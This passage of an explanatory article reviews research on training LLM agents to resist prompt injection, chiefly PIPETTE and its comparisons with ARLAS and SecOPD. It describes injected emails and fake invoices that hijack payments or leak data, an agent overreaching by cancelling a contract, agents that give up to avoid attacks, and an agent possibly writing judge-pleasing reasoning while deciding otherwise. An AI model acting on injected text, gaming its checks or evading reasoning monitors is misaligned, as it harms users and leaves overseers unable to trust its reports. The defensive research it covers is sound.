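SecOPD trains the model to behave as if the injection weren't there, so the model's reasoning never mentions it. Peng and colleagues warn that this could weaken monitors that look for signs of an attack in the agent's reasoning.

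The methods above all train on attacks that developers wrote or collected beforehand. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an attacker and an agent together, in a system called ARLAS. The agent carries out tasks on web pages while holding made-up private details, such as a password. If it leaks any of them, the attacker gets a reward of 1 and the agent gets −1. If it finishes the task without a leak, the agent gets 1 and the attacker gets −1. If it does neither, both get −1, so giving up is penalized as much as leaking.

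The attacker always faces the newest agent, but the agent faces a random choice of all the attackers so far. Otherwise the agent might forget how to resist earlier attacks as it learns to resist new ones. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the final attacker succeeded 55% of the time against the original agent and 37% against the trained one, which is still too high for an agent with access to real passwords. When nobody attacked it, the agent's task completion rate also rose from 38% to 56%, mostly because of an initial stage in which it imitated successful runs by a larger model.

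### PIPETTE's two checks

Before each action, a PIPETTE-trained agent makes two checks in its reasoning:

- Does the latest tool result contain an instruction or any other attempt to redirect the task?
- Does every tool call it plans serve a goal that the user authorised?

Under the second check, the agent may use outside data to fill in details of the user's goal, but not to justify a new goal. It can therefore take the payment amount from an invoice. It should also be able to enter a one-time password that the bank has emailed, because the password is needed for the payment the user asked for.

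For the electricity bill, the checks should give these answers:

| Situation | Does the result try to redirect the task? | Does the planned call serve an authorised goal? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email tells the agent to forward the inbox | Yes | No |
| The price has risen, and the agent plans to cancel the contract | No | No |
| A notice with the invoice gives a new account number | Perhaps | Yes, it pays the bill |
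| A fake invoice contains only the attacker's account number | No | Yes, it pays the bill |

The second check should stop the agent from cancelling, although no attacker is involved. He and colleagues don't test this kind of overreach.

The two payee cases are harder because an account number is the kind of detail that outside data may supply. A change-of-account notice may be genuine, and a fake invoice contains nothing that would alert the agent. If the invoice is the only source for the payee, reasoning about the request won't show that the number is wrong. Like an external checker, the agent needs a second source, such as the user's earlier payments.

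The first check also covers only the latest result. If the agent reads a planted instruction early in the task and acts on it four steps later, it has to rely on the second check to catch the problem.

### Training the agent to make the checks

The training starts with examples that the agent writes itself, so He and colleagues don't need a larger model to write them. They prompt the untrained model to carry out tasks while making both checks in its reasoning, then train it on 384 of these runs.

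Reinforcement learning follows, for 200 steps. At each step, the agent attempts 12 tasks six times each. A quarter of the tasks are free of attacks, and the rest contain injections from the varied collection that PIPETTE-Red assembled. Each run earns two rewards:

- **Outcome:** 1 if the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.
- **Checks:** the share of the checks that the agent made properly over the run, as judged by another language model, Qwen3-14B. This reward has half the weight of the outcome.

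The outcome reward by itself gives poor feedback. Suppose the agent tries six times to pay the electricity bill, and each time an email tells it to forward the inbox. In one run it pays the bill and ignores the email, in another it notices the email and stops, and in the other four it forwards the inbox. The first run earns 1 and the others earn 0. Once these rewards are normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation, the first run scores about 2.24 and each of the others about −0.45, so the run that stopped scores the same as the four that forwarded the inbox.

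The run where the agent stopped gets the same score as the four where it leaked the inbox, though stopping did far less harm and needs a different correction. The score also applies to every token in a run, so training on the four leaks discourages the agent from searching for the invoice, opening it and reading the amount, which were all correct steps, as well as from forwarding the inbox. An agent that becomes less willing to open documents will tend to give up on tasks that depend on them.

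A model has a more direct incentive to give up if the reward covers only the attack. Peng and colleagues tested a single reward for the whole answer, based on whether the model followed the injection, so a model that did nothing could receive the full reward. They also trained the model to keep its behaviour on clean inputs close to the original, but its completion rate on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks was still ten percentage points lower.

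PIPETTE-Blue therefore adds a score for each token. During training, the developers know exactly which text is the injection. They take the tokens that the agent wrote and have the model calculate how likely each one would have been under two different instructions. The safe instruction quotes the injection and tells the agent to ignore it. The unsafe one quotes it and tells the agent to follow it. For a token y,

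r(y) = log [p(y, safe instruction) / p(y, unsafe instruction)]

The training subtracts the average r, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1, and adds it to the score for the whole run.

For example, in one of the runs that scored −0.45, if the average r is 0, the token that starts the forwarding call might have a probability of 2% under the safe instruction and 60% under the unsafe one. Its r is −3.4, which the limit raises to −2, so its total score is −0.65. A token from the step that reads the amount might have a probability of 70% under the safe instruction and 20% under the unsafe one. Its r is about 1.25, so its total is about −0.32. Both tokens still get a negative score, but the training now discourages forwarding the inbox about twice as strongly as reading the invoice.

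He and colleagues use a pair of instructions because adding even a safe instruction changes the text's format, which alone can change the probabilities. For example, the agent could become more likely to end its reasoning early. Both instructions have the same format, so most of that effect should cancel out. Unlike in SecOPD, the injection remains visible during scoring, so the agent can learn to recognise it while still using the genuine data around it.

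### Which part of the training did the work?

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with and without these parts on the same attacks. They then tested each version with ChatInject on 420 cases, and on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Successful attacks, of 420 | User tasks completed under attack, of 420 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
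|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 194 | 134 | 60 |
| Outcome reward only | 15 | 191 | 58 |
| Outcome reward and checks | 10 | 239 | 59 |
| Outcome reward, checks and token score | 6 | 244 | 63 |

Most of the security came from the outcome reward and the varied attacks, before the agent had learned to make either check. Adding the checks stopped only five more attacks, which could be chance. The clear benefit was 48 more user tasks completed under attack. The checks therefore seem to have helped the agent continue the user's task despite an injection more than they helped it resist one.

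Even that benefit may not come entirely from the checks, because the version without them also lacked the 384 starting examples, which included some simple attacks. The token score's improvements were small in all three columns, and each could be chance. However, Peng and colleagues found a much larger advantage for scoring tokens over whole answers, which makes it more plausible that the token score helps.

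The checks may matter more when the rest of the training is weaker. In a June 2026 paper on RETA, a closely related system, He and colleagues added reasoning about the user's task to training by imitation. The attack success rate fell from 19.6% to 4.19% for static attacks and from 40.0% to 27.5% for an adaptive genetic search. The agent also regained 5.1 percentage points of benign utility.

### About 250 attempts per task

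The main test of PIPETTE used adaptive attacks on the 40 AgentDojo task pairs chosen for their vulnerability. One small language model wrote injections, and another scored how close each attempt came to success. The attacker could see the agent's tool calls and their results. TAP could make up to 250 attempts on each pair, and the genetic search up to 248. A pair counted as hijacked if any attempt succeeded.

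| Model and training | Attack success, TAP | Attack success, genetic search | Utility under attack, TAP | Utility under attack, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
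| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instruction hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 82.5% |

The number of tasks hijacked by the genetic search fell from 28 to 2 out of 40 on Qwen3.6-27B, and from 37 to 4 out of 40 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Those drops are far too large to be chance, but the remaining rates are much less certain. Two hijacks in 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%, and four with about 3% to 24%. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy, so its initial 37 hijacks also show that a hierarchy may give little protection by itself.

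PIPETTE had an advantage over SecOPD in this comparison because He and colleagues trained it on agent tasks that use some of the same tools as AgentDojo, while Peng and colleagues trained SecOPD on general text tasks.

After retraining, Qwen3.6-27B completed 35 of the 40 users' tasks under TAP and 36 under the genetic search, down from 39 under each. But the earlier figure includes runs in which the agent also did the attacker's task. Under the genetic search, the attacker succeeded against the original model in 28 of the 40 runs, so that model completed at most 12 users' tasks without being hijacked. The retrained model completed at least 34 without being hijacked.

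Without an attack, the same model completed 90 of 97 ordinary tasks after retraining, down from 91 before. The drop was larger under one simple static attack, where the number of users' tasks completed fell from 384 to 368 of 420. That attack had never succeeded against the original model, so there were no hijacks for retraining to prevent. Averaged over five static attacks, however, utility under attack rose slightly.

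### Can a misled agent judge itself?

An injection that gets the agent to pay a different account may also convince it that the payment serves the user's goal, because the same model reads the injection, runs the checks and writes the call. An outside checker that never sees the injection doesn't have this problem.

The adaptive tests provide a partial answer, since hundreds of attempts rarely found an injection that got past the retrained agents. However, He and colleagues ran both searches with their standard prompts, which don't mention PIPETTE. The attackers could adjust to what the agent did, but nobody told them about its two checks or asked them to write text that would pass both. This is an important test to leave out, because the paper's own threat model includes an attacker who knows how the defence works.

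The written checks also may not determine what the agent does. The agent earns a reward for reasoning that another model accepts as a proper check, so it could learn to write acceptable reasoning while deciding on some other basis. The results on Qwen3-4B give some reason to suspect this, because the version trained without the checks already resisted most attacks. He and colleagues have no experiment that settles the question. One test would be to change a written check's conclusion from "authorised" to "not authorised" and see whether the agent still makes the call. Until someone does this, a company shouldn't treat the agent's written approval as evidence that a call was safe.

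The attackers were also weak. The models that wrote and scored the injections had about four billion parameters each, while the largest agent they attacked had 27 billion. They still hijacked most tasks on the two larger models before retraining, so they were strong enough to show an improvement. But a better-equipped attacker might do much more damage, and He and colleagues concede that a larger budget might produce more successes. They also didn't train an attacker specifically against the finished agent, which Peng and colleagues did with SecOPD.

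Finally, PIPETTE runs for only one round. It collects attacks on the original agent and retrains it, but doesn't collect new attacks on the retrained agent. He and colleagues acknowledge that this can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after retraining. But they argue that the reward for new strategies keeps the attacker exploring during its one round, and that a second attacker starting from the original model might succeed too rarely to learn anything.

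There are ways around the second point, which is a practical difficulty. The next round could start with the attacker already trained for 250 steps, and PISmith has a method for learning from rare successes. Wang and colleagues ran many rounds with ARLAS by continuing from the trained attacker each time. *CoER* (2026) also develops the attacker and defender together. Further rounds would probably find new weaknesses, but they don't guarantee a secure agent, as ARLAS's remaining 37% shows.

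No one seems to have published an independent replication of PIPETTE yet. He et al. say they will release the code when the paper is published. Help Net Security reported their results but didn't repeat the experiments.

Earlier defences have done worse when other researchers tested them. Peng and colleagues report that attacks on SecOPD succeeded 9.0% of the time and that the agent completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. When He and colleagues tested the released model, the genetic search succeeded on 30% of their 40 difficult cases, and the agent completed 84.5% of ordinary tasks. The attack tests differ too much to compare directly, but PIPETTE's own figures may well get worse when someone else attacks it.
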